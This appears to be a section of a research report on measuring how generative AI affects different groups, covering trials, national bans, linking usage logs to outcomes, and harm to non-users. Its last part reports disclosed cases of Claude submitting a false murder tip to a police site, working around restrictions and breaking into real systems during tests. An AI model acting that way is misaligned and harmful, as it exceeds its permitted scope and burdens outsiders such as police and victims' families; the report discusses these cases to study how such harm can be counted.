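This can happen because the people in the bottom tenth change. Suppose three people score 60, 62 and 90, and there are 10 points to hand out. If the first person gets all 10, the scores become 70, 62 and 90, and the lowest is 62. If the first two people split the points equally, the scores become 65, 67 and 90, and the lowest is 65. An evaluator who follows only the group chosen at the start would report the first option as a success and miss the people who are now at the bottom. The starting group was also an estimate, made before anyone saw the real labels, so it may have left out some of the people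 who were worst off.

The effect on a finished model may be small. When the researchers trained models under four settings of the priorities, each measure of how well the models predicted people's preferences varied by at most 0.13 points. A model that predicts someone's preferences well can still give them bad advice, which is a reason to measure outcomes directly.

### Trials of access to a model

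*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial with real outcomes, run in Kenya in 2023. The researchers randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners access through WhatsApp to an adviser based on GPT-4, and gave the others ordinary business guides. They surveyed the owners' revenue and profit three times beforehand and four times in the two months afterwards.

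They found no significant average effect. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made owners whose businesses had been struggling do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed the loss among the owners least able to afford it.

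The uneven effect seems to come from how people used the advice. Weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions and got similar suggestions. Weaker performers more often followed generic ones, such as advertising and cutting prices, while stronger performers picked changes that suited their businesses, such as using another source of power during blackouts. The tool's design probably mattered too, because it gave three to five suggestions per question and left owners to work out which were bad.

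In a later trial, by contrast, AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated adults. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem in late 2025. Participants had to use several sources of information to write a reply to their boss explaining the problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.139, because the less educated group gained 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group gained 0.834.

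Here the gap between more and less educated people narrowed mainly because the model supplied reasoning and writing that less educated people found harder. A gap remained partly because more educated people wrote more detailed prompts. When the assistant was gone, less educated people who had used it still did slightly better than those who hadn't, by 0.171 standard deviations.

The two results are compatible because the Argentine problem could be solved using only what was on the screen, while the Kenyan adviser could not observe the shop, its customers or its rivals. *Verified, not generated* (2026) suggests a related explanation for education. AI material should help stronger students most if students have to check it themselves, but weaker students should benefit too if a tutor checks it first.

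*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit that explanation. The researchers taught 318 university students Python or game theory, gave two-thirds of them access to GPT, and then tested everyone without it. Students from higher-ranked universities and those with more prior knowledge tended to gain more. They were also more likely to try a problem before asking GPT, or to check its answer. These habits accounted for 14% to 19% of the background differences in exam scores in game theory and 31% to 32% in Python. But the researchers didn't assign the habits at random, and good habits may simply be a sign of a strong student.

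Researchers have to vary a tool's design to show that the design causes an uneven effect. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied how an AI tutor chose the next Python problem. Personalised choices raised beginners' scores by 0.215 standard deviations (p = 0.012) but had almost no effect for students with prior skill (0.008). Since both groups had a tutor, this difference comes from the tutor's rule for choosing problems.

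A model's design can also determine whether anyone is harmed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Plain access to GPT-4 raised scores on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without GPT-4, by 17%. A version with safeguards for learning largely avoided the harm.

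*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a trial of an AI assistant among customer-service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Access to the assistant cut the time staff needed to identify a customer's problem by 6.4% among the weakest fifth, 10.9% among the middle fifth and 3.9% among the strongest fifth. Not all staff with access used it, but estimates for those who did also showed the largest gains in the middle, so a difference in take-up doesn't explain the pattern. The assistant may suit mid-level staff better, or they may use it better, and the trial can't separate these two causes.

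None of these trials compared models trained on different people's ratings, so they can't show how much averaging ratings harms a minority. A developer could test this by randomly assigning users either the standard model or one tuned to give minority raters more weight, then comparing outcomes by group.

### Outages, bans, releases and withdrawals

Trials are small and short. Natural experiments can cover whole countries, and general-purpose models offer four obvious kinds.

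| Event | What varies | Whom to compare | Outcome to link | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Access, for a few hours | The same workers at the same hour in other weeks | Support requests closed, code submitted | Too short to affect health, learning or income |
| National ban | Access, by country | Residents and people in similar countries | Coding output, exam results | People get round the ban |
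| Staggered release | Access, by date | People who get the model early and late | Sales, test scores | The developer chooses who goes first |
| Withdrawal | Which model people use | Users of the withdrawn model and of others | Time to finish a task, earnings | Most users switch, so it compares two models |

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is the best-known case. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy and other countries. They treated people who had opened an account before 2017 as experienced. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT, which would mean that it had been holding them back. (Cruces and colleagues summarise the result the other way round,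 as a gap that widened in favour of experienced users.)

The evidence covers only a few days. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell sharply after the ban but soon recovered, apparently because people found ways around it. GitHub also does not record who used ChatGPT. If 30% of programmers used it and half of them got around the ban, only 15% lost access. An average change of 1% across all programmers would then mean an average change of nearly 7% among those who lost access.

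ChatGPT became available in most countries at once in November 2022, so researchers compare places or activities it could affect more with those it could affect less. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) used records of 12.8 million new Chinese firms and found that more firms started after the launch in regions with stronger AI skills. Small and first-time founders accounted for all of the increase. This looks like a gain for people with few resources, though a count of new firms doesn't show how many survived or which older firms lost customers to them.

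*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) instead compares courses where students could easily hand work to a chatbot with courses where they couldn't. Universities have records of grades and often of students' backgrounds, so other researchers could make the same kind of comparison for each group. But teachers have also changed their rules and grading since the launch.

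The longer the period studied, the harder it is to attribute changes to one product. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no drop in requests for information in ChatGPT's first six months, before it was widely used. The paper does not attribute changes in 2024 and 2025 to ChatGPT, because by then search engines had begun summarising answers themselves and sending more visitors to Reddit.

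### Joining usage logs to outcomes

Most of these studies had to guess who used the model. Developers know what people asked but rarely what happened to them afterward. A hospital knows that a patient stopped taking her medicine and had a stroke, but not that a chatbot told her it was safe to stop. The hospital may also have recorded her race and age, which the developer would have to infer.

Some researchers have combined records of AI use with other data. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) combined ChatGPT use with people's age, sex, race and education, and estimated that it appealed more to men than to women and more to younger people than to older ones. But usage alone doesn't show who benefited. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gave each student a ChatGPT account so that researchers could compare the students' activity with their results on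 a test about a week later. Patients in *More than Decision Support* (2026) shared their chats and reported what they then discussed with a doctor. Asking people to share their chats works well for volunteers, but those who had an embarrassing or harmful conversation may be the least willing to share it.

A larger study could join the records without letting either side see the other's. With patients' consent, it could work like this:

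1. The developer and the hospital use a shared secret key to turn each person's email address into a code.
2. The developer sends the codes to an independent body with a few facts about usage, such as whether the person asked about medicines. The hospital sends its codes with outcomes and group membership.
3. The independent body, which doesn't have the key, joins the records with matching codes and deletes the codes.
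4. It publishes only totals for each group, after adding a little random noise so that nobody can work out one person's record.

The noise matters most for small groups. Differential privacy, a common method, might add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people to each count. Noise of that size shifts a rate by about 0.14 percentage points in a group of 1,000, but by 7 points in a group of 20. Estimates for small groups therefore need data from several hospitals or years.

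Linking is sometimes unnecessary. If a hospital offers a chatbot to a random half of its patients, it can compare the two halves using only its own records. A developer could release a new version first in randomly chosen regions, and anyone could then compare public figures on exams or hospital admissions across regions. Such a study could show that a group was made worse off, but without logs it would not explain why.

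### People who never use the model

User surveys and logs leave out people who don't use a model but are affected by it, such as applicants whom a manager rejects on a chatbot's advice, readers of machine-written reviews, and owners of websites that AI agents visit.

Competitors can also bear costs. Suppose an AI adviser helps a Kenyan car wash earn 15 more shillings, 10 of which come from the car wash next door. The trial would still show a gain of 15 unless it included the neighbour. To detect such losses, researchers could offer access to 20% of businesses in some towns and 80% in others, chosen at random, and compare the businesses without access in both. If those in the 80% towns earn less, other businesses' use is costing them money. The Colorado child-protection trial included a similar check on families whose scores the teams couldn't see.

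Otherwise, harm to outsiders usually becomes known through disclosures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted forms on real websites or worked around restrictions. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and not forwarded to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. If the tip had reached them, it would have burdened detectives and a grieving family, none of whom had used Claude.

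A disclosure like this proves that such harm can happen, but gives no rate. The number of known cases also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. A fourth was in transcripts that the search had missed. A scan of 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. These counts can't be used to calculate a rate of harm to outsiders, because the transcripts came largely from tests and training. The scan also looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have caught a user who acted on bad advice and hurt someone else.

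In public catalogues too, the number of reports reflects how much attention an incident received, not how many people it hurt. The AI Incident Database lists 16 reports about a Claude model that compromised a company's systems during a test, but only one about several chatbots that allegedly endorsed suicide to someone in distress. Catalogues also count incidents differently. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) puts breaches at three organisations into one entry, while the AI Incident Database seems to number such cases separately.

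To estimate the rate of harm, researchers need to randomly sample occasions when a model acted on or wrote about someone other than its user, then check what happened to that person. This is expensive when harm is rare, because the sample must be large. If reviewers found no harm in 10,000 sampled sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit of a 95% interval), or up to 300,000 harmful sessions in every billion.

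Evaluators can also sample where submissions arrive, by checking the tips a police force receives or the complaints a small-claims court hears. This would reach people whom developers' logs don't identify as affected. But the Philadelphia police didn't know a machine had written the tip until Anthropic told them, so this would work much better if AI agents labelled what they submit.
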